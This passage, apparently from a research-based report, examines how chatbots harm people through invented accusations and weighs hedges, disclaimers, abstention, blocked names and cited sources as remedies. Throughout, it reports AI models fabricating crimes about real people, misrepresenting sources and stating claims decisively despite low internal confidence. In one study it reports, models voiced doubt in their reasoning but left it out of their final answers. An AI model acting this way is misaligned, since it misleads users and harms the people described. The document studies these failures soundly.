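Interviews with eight AI users suggest one reason the indicators had so little effect. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview. If a chatbot were "85 percent confident" that a man had gone to prison for bribery, one reader might conclude that the story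 was probably true, another that most of its details were true, and another that the chatbot had looked at court records.

Eight interviews cannot show how common each interpretation is. Each participant in the experiment also saw only one answer, and people who see such labels every day might learn to use them or to ignore them. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 77 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a legal matter. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

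### General disclaimers

None of these experiments tested a permanent disclaimer like the one below Frederick Riehl's text box. The closest evidence is that labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered belief in true and false headlines by about the same small amount. A permanent disclaimer may lower belief even less if people stop noticing it. Kim and colleagues put their hedges inside the answers partly because users might overlook a warning placed elsewhere.

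At best, a disclaimer could correct a reader's estimate of how often a chatbot is right. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 true claims and 100 false ones about private people, and a reader assumes that 90 percent of its claims are true. A disclaimer that lowered this estimate to 50 percent would make it accurate. But the reader would then give every claim the same 50 percent chance of being true, because the disclaimer applies equally to all of them.

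Now suppose the chatbot hedges 60 of the false claims and 20 of the true ones. A hedged claim then has a 25 percent chance of being true (20 out of 80), and an unhedged claim has a 67 percent chance (80 out of 120). A reader who understood this could better judge which claims to distrust. But the people named in the 40 unhedged false claims are worse off, because those claims now look more credible than they would if the chatbot never hedged.

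### "Allegedly" and the person accused

All these experiments asked people about answers on subjects such as medicine and physics. In *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018) studied what people think of a person after hearing a doubtful report about them.

In their first experiment, 32 Germans, 25 of them women, saw photographs of 64 strangers and heard a sentence about each one. Half the sentences were neutral, such as one about a woman showing a customer a new collection. A quarter stated something terrible as fact, such as "She drowned her baby in the bathtub". The rest reported something similar with a qualifier such as "allegedly", "supposedly" or "people say". The researchers rotated the sentences among the faces and included some famous people so that participants would assume the strangers were real too.

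Participants heard each sentence six times. After a 15-minute break, they rated how likable each person was. In a separate task, they saw the faces again and judged each person negative or neutral, based on what they had heard. A second experiment, with 24 participants, used fewer faces and added good deeds, such as resuscitating a tourist.

| Measure | Neutral report | Bad act stated as fact | Bad act with a qualifier |
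|---|---|---|---|
| Likability, first experiment (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 1.82 | 1.84 |
| Judged negative, first experiment | 7% | 95% | 93% |
| Likability, second experiment (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Judged negative, second experiment | 4% | 92% | 92% |

The qualifiers made no significant difference to any of these figures. They did not slow people's judgments either, and a brain response linked to careful evaluation was about as strong with them as without them. Participants judged 83 percent of people positive when a good deed was stated as fact and 78 percent when it had a qualifier, a difference small enough to be chance. This counts against the researchers' suspicion that people might ignore doubts about bad reports to protect themselves from a possible threat, because good deeds pose no threat.

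People did rate the bad reports as less trustworthy when they had a qualifier. On an 11-point scale, a separate group of 38 people gave the bad reports from the first experiment an average of 6.65 when stated as fact and 5.70 when qualified. In the second experiment, the participants themselves rated the bad reports 7.70 when stated as fact and 6.45 when qualified.

These gaps are small, which is the main weakness of the study, because a small loss of trust should only slightly reduce dislike. Suppose dislike falls in proportion to trust, with trust measured from the bottom of its scale. In the first experiment, the qualifiers reduced trust by about 17 percent. Reports that stated bad acts as fact lowered likability by 1.56 points compared with neutral reports, so reports with a qualifier should have lowered it by about 1.30 points, to 2.08. The actual rating was 1.84 (95 percent confidence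 interval 1.69 to 1.98), so people seem to have discounted the reports less than proportionally. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 2.37, just inside the interval of 1.91 to 2.40, so a proportional discount remains possible there. Treating trustworthiness ratings as probabilities is also a simplification.

Baum and colleagues tested whether the qualifiers truly had no effect on the button judgments. The result was inconclusive for the first experiment and moderately favored no effect for the second. The experiments had few participants, and many of the acts were extreme. Participants also had nothing to lose by misjudging a photograph. People who know the accused, or have to justify a decision about them, might pay more attention to an "allegedly". Still, a later experiment by two of the same researchers, which compared trusted and distrusted news outlets instead of qualifiers,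 had similar results.

### Questions and denials

A sentence can mention an accusation without asserting it. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, which describes experiments with newspaper-style headlines. Some headlines were assertions that a person had done something wrong, some were questions about whether the person had, and others were denials. Readers thought nearly as badly of people named in a question as of people named in an assertion, a result known as the innuendo effect. Denials also made readers think worse of the person, though much less so. When the headline came from a less credible newspaper, assertions lost more of their effect than questions did.

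Google's autocomplete did something similar when it suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", which named an accusation without asserting anything. A chatbot would do the same if it ended an accountant's biography by saying it had found no evidence of fraud. A model can mention a crime without any grounds, but a reader may assume there was a reason to bring it up.

The harm from a denial probably depends on who raised the subject. A plain "no" introduces nothing new if the user asked whether the accountant had committed fraud, but if the user asked only who the accountant was, the denial introduces an accusation the user may never have considered. The headlines are closer to the second case, because readers had not asked about the people in them.

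### Belief and impression

Hedges may affect belief in a claim more than the impression of the person it describes, which would reconcile the results for factual answers and for accusations. Qualifiers lowered the trustworthiness of bad reports by 9.5 percent of the scale's range in Baum and colleagues' first experiment and 12.5 percent in their second. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, hedges lowered confidence in the AI's answers from 3.88 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, or by 11 percent of its range. People therefore seem to have doubted hedged accusations about as much as hedged medical answers. Trustworthiness is not quite the same as belief, but the comparison suggests that people understood the doubt and did not apply it to their opinion of the person.

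Memory could also explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' participants could see the hedge while they answered, but Baum and colleagues' participants saw only a face, at least 15 minutes after hearing the report. They may have remembered the drowned baby and forgotten the "allegedly". If so, a hedge's effect on belief might also fade with time. Or "allegedly" may be a weak hedge, because it implies that somebody has made the allegation, whereas "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt.

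One experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would ask a chatbot about fictitious job applicants. Its answers would state misconduct as fact, qualify it with "allegedly", qualify it with "I'm not sure, but", or omit it. Participants would then estimate how likely the accusation was to be true, rate how much they liked the applicant, and decide whether to offer an interview. Some would do this with the answer in front of them and others a week later.

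If hedges weaken belief in a claim but not the bad impression it leaves, people who see a hedged answer should rate the claim as less likely to be true but shouldn't like the applicant any more, even while the answer is in view. If memory is responsible, hedges should weaken both the belief and the impression at first and neither after a week. If "allegedly" is just too weak, "I'm not sure" should weaken both more. Each group would need about 400 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, far more than Baum and colleagues had.

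### Calibration and the wording of answers

In the experiments on hedges, researchers chose which claims to hedge. In a real product that choice depends on the model, so the value of its hedges depends partly on its calibration. If a model makes ten claims about ten people, each with 70 percent confidence, about seven will be true if it is well calibrated. If only four are true, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

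Researchers usually sort a model's claims into groups by confidence, measure this gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error. If the same model also made 30 claims with 90 percent confidence, and 27 of them were true, that group would have no gap. The overall error would be:

(10 × 30 + 30 × 0) / 40 = 7.5 percentage points

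Good calibration does not protect every person a model describes. If a model makes one claim about each of ten people with 70 percent confidence, and seven of the claims are true, three people still have a false claim made about them, and the confidence figure doesn't show which three. A model that expresses 70 percent confidence in all its claims is perfectly calibrated if 70 percent of them are true, but its hedges are no more informative than a general disclaimer because they don't distinguish true claims from false ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) nevertheless argues that calibration should be a main target of evaluation and training, because poor calibration underlies many failures that researchers usually study separately.

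### Whether models hedge the right claims

Models hedge poorly by default, and asking them to hedge helps some much more than others. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used a small model trained on human ratings to convert the wording of answers into confidence scores, then compared the scores with accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 54 points, which fell to 20 when the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain. Its wording also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same instruction barely changed GPT-5's error, which went from 47.1 to 46.7 points. Newer models have since replaced both.

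Training can also help, though unevenly. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on answers whose hedges reflected how consistently the model answered each question. When they asked it questions without mentioning hedges, its calibration error fell from 44.0 to 28.4 points on one set, but only from 77.8 to 75.5 points on SimpleQA.

Wording can match a model's internal confidence even when the answer is wrong. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this match by asking a model the same question another 20 times. The share of new answers that supported a claim served as the model's internal confidence in it. Another model rated how decisively the original answer had stated each claim, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is:

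faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

For example, if a model's answer includes an unhedged claim that only 2 of the 20 new answers support, the score is 0.1. The accusation against Mark Walters may have been such a claim, since it did not recur the next day.

Without any instruction to hedge, 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54 for how well their wording matched their certainty, no better than wording chosen at random. They often answered decisively even when their repeated answers disagreed. The best simple instruction for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Two methods meant to align confidence with accuracy cut scores from above 0.5 to below 0.3. Liu and colleagues got better results from prompts that told models to reflect on their own certainty, which raised scores by up to 61 percent.

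A model might still use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, which readers could learn to interpret. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. They measured each model's average internal confidence when it used a given phrase on one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence on others. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on different ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its internal confidence differed very little from phrase to phrase.

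The clearest distinction was between hedged and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked phrases by confidence in much the same order across tasks, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when they left out unhedged sentences. A reader may therefore learn something from seeing a hedge, but not much from whether it is "possibly" or "probably".

Part of the problem is turning numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer, and asked them to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they did not reliably choose phrases expressing greater likelihood for higher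 probabilities. They did even worse when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Giving them the key statistics directly did not solve the problem. Seven of the nine were open models, most of them small, so the overall result is weaker evidence about the strongest systems, although the study also included GPT-5.4.

### The hedge an invented accusation would need

None of these tests of models' wording focused on accusations, for which an accurate hedge would have to be unusually strong. If a model has no source and guesses at an offense, a court and a date, the chance that all three are right is probably well below 1 percent, but ordinary hedges suggest much better odds. Tao and colleagues sorted model-written sentences by confidence. For one of their training sets, they assigned 25 percent to the lowest level short of declining to answer, which included sentences with phrases such as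 "maybe" and "there's a chance". Readers also differ over what a hedge means. The researchers consider both 30 and 70 percent reasonable interpretations of "I believe".

A model that writes "Jane Doe may have faced a lawsuit in 2019 over missing client funds" without evidence can therefore greatly overstate the odds that she did, despite the hedge. A more accurate version would add that the claim is almost certainly false, but then there would be no reason to mention the lawsuit. If Wegner's findings apply to chatbots, even that version could harm Doe's reputation, and the next person to repeat it might leave out the disclaimer.

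## Declining to answer and showing sources

A chatbot that has no evidence of a lawsuit against Jane Doe can leave the lawsuit out instead of hedging about it. That would protect her, but a model that abstains whenever it is unsure also withholds true answers, and users dislike such abstentions. Showing sources lets the model answer and the reader check the answer. This works only if readers look at the sources and the sources support the claim.

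### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a right answer is worth b, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering gains p × b on average and loses (1 − p) × c. The gain exceeds the loss when:

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If the harm is nine times as great as the good, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as great, to 99 percent.

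Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests reward guessing. They propose that each question include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or nine points, and for 99 percent it is 99 points.

Ideally, the penalty would match the real-world harm of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that everyone grades models the same way. That makes sense for an exam, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about real people can't leave the threshold arbitrary, and its users will rarely state one.

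The harm from a wrong answer, c, is much greater for an accusation than for most facts. A made-up conviction can lose someone a job, which is far worse than the nuisance of a wrong birthday. The benefit of a right answer, b, may also be greater, for instance when a firm is about to hire an embezzler. But the firm can often get the same information from court records or a former employer, so it loses less when the chatbot abstains than the applicant loses when the chatbot is wrong.

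Most of the harm from a wrong answer also falls on someone outside the conversation. Suppose a right answer about an applicant benefits an employer by 1, and a wrong one harms the employer by 1 and the applicant by 98. If only the employer's interests count, a chatbot should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, but if the applicant's count as well, the threshold rises to 99 percent. A developer who tunes a chatbot to please its users will tend toward the lower threshold, because the applicant never rates the answer.

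Abstaining can also do harm, such as frustrating the user. If that harm is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(b + c). With a and b both equal to 1, it falls from 90 to 80 percent when c is 9, but only from 99 to 98 percent when c is 99. Users' frustration is therefore a reasonable argument for guessing about trivia, but a poor one for guessing whether someone committed a crime, because a wrong answer there does much more harm.

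Any of these thresholds would rule out a detailed accusation that a model has made up, since its chance of being right is probably well below 1 percent. The difficulty is getting the model to detect that the chance is low and withhold the accusation.

### Whether models apply a threshold

Models' default threshold for answering may be too low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6 percent. By the formula above, that threshold would be right if a mistake did less than two thirds as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be true in a quiz, but not for a question about someone's criminal record.

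Telling a model the threshold helps only partly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in Nature, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions with stated scoring rules. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

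The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the rules gave no credit for abstaining, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, because the model abstained on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. When the rules deducted one point for a mistake and the question stated this, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The same safeguard can therefore look harmful or useful depending on how a test scores errors.

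This check should work well against accusations that a model produces more or less at random, which may be how the one against Mark Walters arose. It would work less well if an association led the model to the same wrong answer each time, as may have happened with Brian Hood.

Smaller models may not use the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, instructing them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

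Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to judge their own knowledge. He stated the threshold and asked whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is comparing its confidence with the stakes, since the model may only be responding to the wording.

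A developer could instead use separate software to apply the threshold to the model's estimate of its own accuracy. In Moon's tests, this guaranteed that the model never answered more often as the threshold rose. But when he adjusted the estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to another set, the method did worse at the 75 percent threshold than the simple line about abstaining. A threshold that works for trivia could similarly fail on questions about private people.

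### Questions models should and shouldn't decline

*AbstentionBench* (2025) shows how hard it is for models to abstain on the right questions, although newer models have since replaced the 20 it tested. It gave them more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered directly. Some had no known answer, some lacked necessary details and others, such as a request for details of an imaginary lawsuit, rested on a false assumption. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions and almost never on another. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

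After being trained to reason through problems step by step, two models abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built on. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. An instruction describing situations that call for abstention helped both these models and ordinary ones. These results depend on another AI model's judgment of what counted as abstention, which agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

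The opposite mistake is declining a question the model could have answered. *HalluLens* (2025) measured this with 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen in training. The table converts its results into shares of all questions. The last two columns give the total score per 100 questions if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses either one point or nine.

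| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 9 | −337 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 20 | −73 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 19% | 24% | −5 | −200 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 1 | −65 |

GPT-4o gave the most right answers, so it would score highest on a test that counts only right answers. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher once the penalty for an error reaches about two thirds of a point. If nine points were deducted for each error, all four models would have scored better by declining every question.

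Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often as the large Llama model but was wrong about twice as often, so caution alone doesn't make a model safe. It has to know a lot or decline the questions it would get wrong, and preferably both. The questions came from well-edited Wikipedia pages. Models would have fewer correct answers to give about private people, so declining more often should lose fewer of them.

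### What users think of refusals

Users seem to prefer a wrong answer to no answer. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues asked 599 Americans to rate an AI system's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. About half of the answers were true, and the researchers used AI models to invent the rest. One group saw only answers. In the other groups, the system declined to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a short explanation.

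Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then invented ones, then refusals. On a five-point scale, they rated true answers about 0.75 points higher than invented ones, and answers of both kinds about 1.9 points higher than refusals. They preferred invented answers to refusals even though they noticed some of the difference in quality, rating the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones.

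If a developer used these ratings to decide when a model should answer, the confidence threshold would be zero, because even an answer certain to be wrong would please users more than an honest refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could teach models to guess.

Explaining refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare. The system explained that it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. When it refused twice, the explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Even with only two refusals, both explained, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 for the system that always answered.

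Refusals did less damage to people's opinion of the whole system. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. However, people who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from invented ones, so the users who most want an answer may also be the most easily misled by an invented one.

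Participants also thought that answers from the system that sometimes refused were no more accurate or confident than those from the system that never refused. This is disappointing for a company that hopes users will reward caution, but mildly reassuring for someone a chatbot has falsely accused, since readers apparently don't assume that a chatbot that declines some questions must be right about the rest.

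None of the questions concerned accusations, and the researchers avoided polarizing subjects. Participants did not choose the questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. A parent asking about a babysitter might find a refusal more frustrating, or might prefer it to a guess. No comparable experiment has asked people to choose between a refusal and an answer that might include an invented crime.

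### Blocked names

A blunt way to stop false claims about a person is to stop a chatbot from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It broke off mid-reply with a message that it was unable to produce a response. Users soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to bribery, and Jonathan Turley, whom it had falsely linked to sexual misconduct.

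OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. Companies use such blocks to protect people from false claims, but this one led people to make up new claims to explain it. A popular one was that an environmentalist from the Rothschild banking family, who shares the name, had arranged for it to be blocked. He told the newspaper that he had made no such request.

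This kind of filter matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone with the same name and blocks true statements along with false ones. The filter on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal, but also from reporting that he had exposed the bribery. A filter on the name alone might also miss a reply that described him only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire. The filters also gave strangers a way to disrupt the service. Ars Technica reported that hiding a blocked name in an image could interrupt a ChatGPT session.

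A refusal can also reveal, or seem to reveal, something about a person. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 job applicants have a conviction, and that a chatbot declines to discuss 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. An employer who gets a refusal could work out that the applicant has a 32 percent chance of having a conviction (45 in 140), up from 5 percent. If the chatbot declined to discuss any of the 1,000, a refusal would reveal nothing.

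Whether to decline should therefore depend on the type of question, not on what the model finds or invents. "I don't answer questions about private people's criminal records" applies equally to everyone. "I can't discuss the allegations against her" implies that there are allegations, so it works like the headlines that produced the innuendo effect. Neither the refusals Nahar and colleagues tested nor the filters provide evidence of how readers judge a person whom a chatbot won't discuss.

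Instead of blocking a list of names, developers can train a model to decline questions about private people in general. The Apertus models declined most requests for biographies of private people, and this did not depend on a record of who had complained. Since 2023 OpenAI has also accepted requests to keep personal data out of ChatGPT's answers, weighing each request against the public interest. Unlike a list or a request form, general training protects people who never discover or report a false claim about themselves. But training is less reliable than a filter, as the exceptions in Serbian showed.

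### Refusal, neutrality and rebuttal

Some questions already contain an accusation, and an audit described in *Just Asking Questions* (2025) shows the main ways a model can respond. In November 2024, researchers asked seven chatbots, counting two modes of xAI's Grok separately, about nine conspiracy theories. They wrote as a "casually curious" person who had heard something and wanted to know more.

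*Supplementary Materials for "Just Asking Questions"* lists 88 questions, many of which presuppose that a real person is guilty. The researchers asked chatbots why Barack Obama had forged his birth certificate, how Joe Biden had organized the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and how Elon Musk had used his Starlink satellites to cheat in an election. The researchers planted these falsehoods, but the chatbots faced much the same choice as they would if somebody asked about an imaginary fraud case.

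Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash declined 36 of the questions, mainly on political subjects, with one of three stock replies. One reply stated that Gemini could make mistakes about elections and politics and suggested trying Google Search. This avoided repeating an accusation but gave the user no reason to doubt it. It also directed the user to another Google product, whose AI summaries prompted several of the current lawsuits.

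Grok more often gave both sides, especially in its "Fun Mode". Asked in that mode whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it wrote, "There's evidence of smoke, but where there's smoke, there could be fire". The answer accused nobody outright, but it invited suspicion without offering any evidence. Other chatbots also treated both sides too equally on some subjects. One version of ChatGPT began an answer about John F. Kennedy's assassination with the theory that the CIA was involved, and only later added that there was no concrete evidence for it.

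Perplexity, an AI search service, most consistently corrected false assumptions and directed users to reliable sources. When given a question that assumed someone had told the Secret Service to let the attack on Trump happen, it replied that there was no evidence of this and that security failures and poor communication were to blame. FitzGerald, one of the researchers, considers its answers the most constructive of the seven.

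Leading questions did not make the chatbots much more likely to accept the conspiracy theories. The chatbots gave a factual rebuttal to 78 percent of leading questions, compared with 73 percent of neutral ones. Jung and Gonen's results for nonexistent events were much less reassuring, probably because people have debunked these conspiracy theories many times and the rebuttals are in the models' training data. A false accusation against an accountant has no such record of rebuttals. The model can truthfully reply that it knows of no evidence, but it usually can't show that the accusation is false.

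The researchers judged the chatbots' answers but did not measure their effect on people's beliefs. They suspect that refusing to answer a question could drive curious people toward worse sources, which is plausible, but they did not test it. All of the chatbots have also changed since 2024. Still, once a user has raised an accusation, a direct answer about the lack of evidence may correct a false belief, while a refusal or a show of balance is unlikely to.

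### Whether readers open the links

Links let readers check an answer for themselves, but few do so in ordinary searches. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary.

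These figures cover every kind of search, and many people had no need to check a recipe or the time of a match. An employer would probably check an applicant's supposed conviction more carefully. But users have to suspect an error before they check, and even a fabricated reference can make an answer seem reliable if nobody opens it.

Sources can still reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. In 2025 Kim and two colleagues from the study of first-person hedges published an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. Participants relied more on the AI's answers, right or wrong, when it gave supporting explanations, but they relied less on wrong answers when it provided sources. The effect might be smaller in daily use, since participants in an experiment know they have a question to get right.

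### Passages, articles and explanations

The form of the supporting material matters too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to check an AI's answers about three articles on threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, about 30 percent of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was correct.

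Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (81 to 86 percent), but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

| What participants could check | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
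|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs from it | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% |

People who saw the AI's explanation worked fastest and missed more than half of the errors. They were about as confident in their judgments as the other groups. The researchers had told the second AI to always defend the answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The result would probably have been worse if it had followed the instruction every time.

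Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they unexpectedly placed more trust in the AI that had written the original answers. They had apparently taken the second AI's agreement as evidence that the first was reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot to check its own accusation, or another chatbot's, could make the same mistake.

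The paragraphs had the opposite drawback, since participants who saw them rejected more right answers. That is a problem for most uses, but it is acceptable for accusations. An employer who ignores a true accusation because three paragraphs didn't clearly support it can still look for better evidence, whereas an applicant who loses a job over a false accusation may never find out why.

For simple facts, such as where a study took place, participants were about equally accurate with each kind of support. For lists and summaries, those who had the full article were more accurate than those who had the AI's explanation. An accusation is often closer to a summary, because the reader has to establish who accused whom, of what, and how the case ended, and a three-paragraph excerpt from a court report might leave out the acquittal.

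Irons and colleagues excluded work by participants who hardly opened the supporting material, so their results describe people who checked. The difference between that group and ordinary readers could outweigh any difference between types of support. In a hypothetical case, 100 people receive a false accusation, and the number who read the sources depends on where they appear. If the sources are behind a link that 10 people open, and 74 percent of those notice the error, about seven people are corrected. If the relevant paragraphs are in the answer itself, 50 people read them and 81 percent of those notice the error, about 40 are corrected. The 10 and 50 are invented, but a gap like this would make the placement of sources matter more than their format.

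### Citations that don't support the claim

Looking up a source helps an AI model only if its answer represents the source correctly, and AI search has often failed at this. In 2023 researchers at Stanford examined answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which coordinated the study, reported serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers.

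Both studies are too old to give a current error rate, and neither measured accusations separately. Models with web access have generally become more accurate since then. But some of the lawsuits allege the same failure in more recent products, as with the Wikipedia citation for James Keene's supposed life sentence.

A mismatched citation can be worse for the accused than no citation. Readers who don't open it may assume that a newspaper or court has confirmed the claim. Those who do may find a real report about a real crime, as with two of the sources that Google cited about Wolf River Electric. They must then notice that the report doesn't name the firm, which is harder than noticing a dead link.

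A company could guard against this by letting its model state an accusation only if it quotes a passage that names the person and describes the accusation. Software could check that the quoted words appear on the cited page. The rule would catch most claims the model had invented from nothing, because there would be no such passage to quote.

Showing sources would not expose a published lie or a chatbot's earlier invention that had since appeared on a website. It also would not protect Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator whom Bing confused with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. An employer could read an accurate quotation about the terrorist and still think it described the educator.

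## What honesty requires of a model asked about a person

A model can mislead a reader with an accurate sentence about someone else who has the same name, so honesty requires more than true sentences. Discussions of honest AI often treat four demands as one: that a model state only what is true, match its confidence to its evidence, leave no false impression, and do no unjustified harm to the person it describes. The last is closer to fairness than to honesty in the usual sense, because the person described is seldom the one talking to the model.

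### Four demands on one answer

An answer can meet some of these demands and fail others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Jane Doe, the invented accountant, whom nobody has ever accused of taking client money.

| Reply | True | Confidence fits the evidence | No false impression | No unjustified harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a guessed birthday as fact and happens to be right | Yes | No | No | Yes |
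| "I can't confirm that Doe took client money" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reports, with a source, that she shoplifted at 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I have no reliable information about her" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lucky guess misleads the reader about where the date came from. The remark about client money is literally true and suitably hedged, but readers will assume that someone has raised the matter. The shoplifting really happened, and the reader gets an accurate picture of it, but a firm learns almost nothing from it about an adult accountant, and it could lose her the job.

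"Allegedly" causes the same problem. In "Jane Doe allegedly took client money", the word lowers the stated confidence, as it should when there is no evidence, but it also implies that someone has accused her. If nobody has, the sentence is false on a strict reading. Many people use the word loosely to mean "possibly", and on that reading the sentence can pass as cautious. Either way, readers will think someone has accused Doe.

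### Knowing and implying

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert something only if they know it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion. It would also explain why, in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone who hasn't seen the result shouldn't flatly tell a ticket holder that their ticket lost. The speaker would almost certainly be right but wouldn't know it.

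The same reasoning applies to saying that someone has a clean record. A model that said this about every accountant without looking anything up would nearly always be right, but it would be guessing, and a firm might hire an embezzler as a result. The model could instead say "I know of no criminal record," which it can support.

Williamson's rule seems to require a speaker with beliefs, which a model may not have. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, instead asks whether the speaker has good enough grounds for the claim. She describes a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher asserts properly, although she doesn't believe what she says and so can't know it. If a model accurately repeats a mistaken report from a reliable newspaper, Williamson would call the assertion improper but excusable,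 while Lackey could call it proper. Both would call a confabulated accusation improper, because it has no grounds.

Neither rule covers what a statement implies. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) starts from the idea that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for an unstated point that would make sense of it. Grice's example is a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The letter contains no criticism, but readers will conclude that the candidate is bad at philosophy.

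This explains why an unprompted "there is no evidence that she committed fraud" makes readers suspicious of Doe. Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel such an implication, for instance by adding "and nobody has ever suggested that she did". Wegner's results for denials suggest that readers may remain suspicious even though the addition logically cancels the implication.

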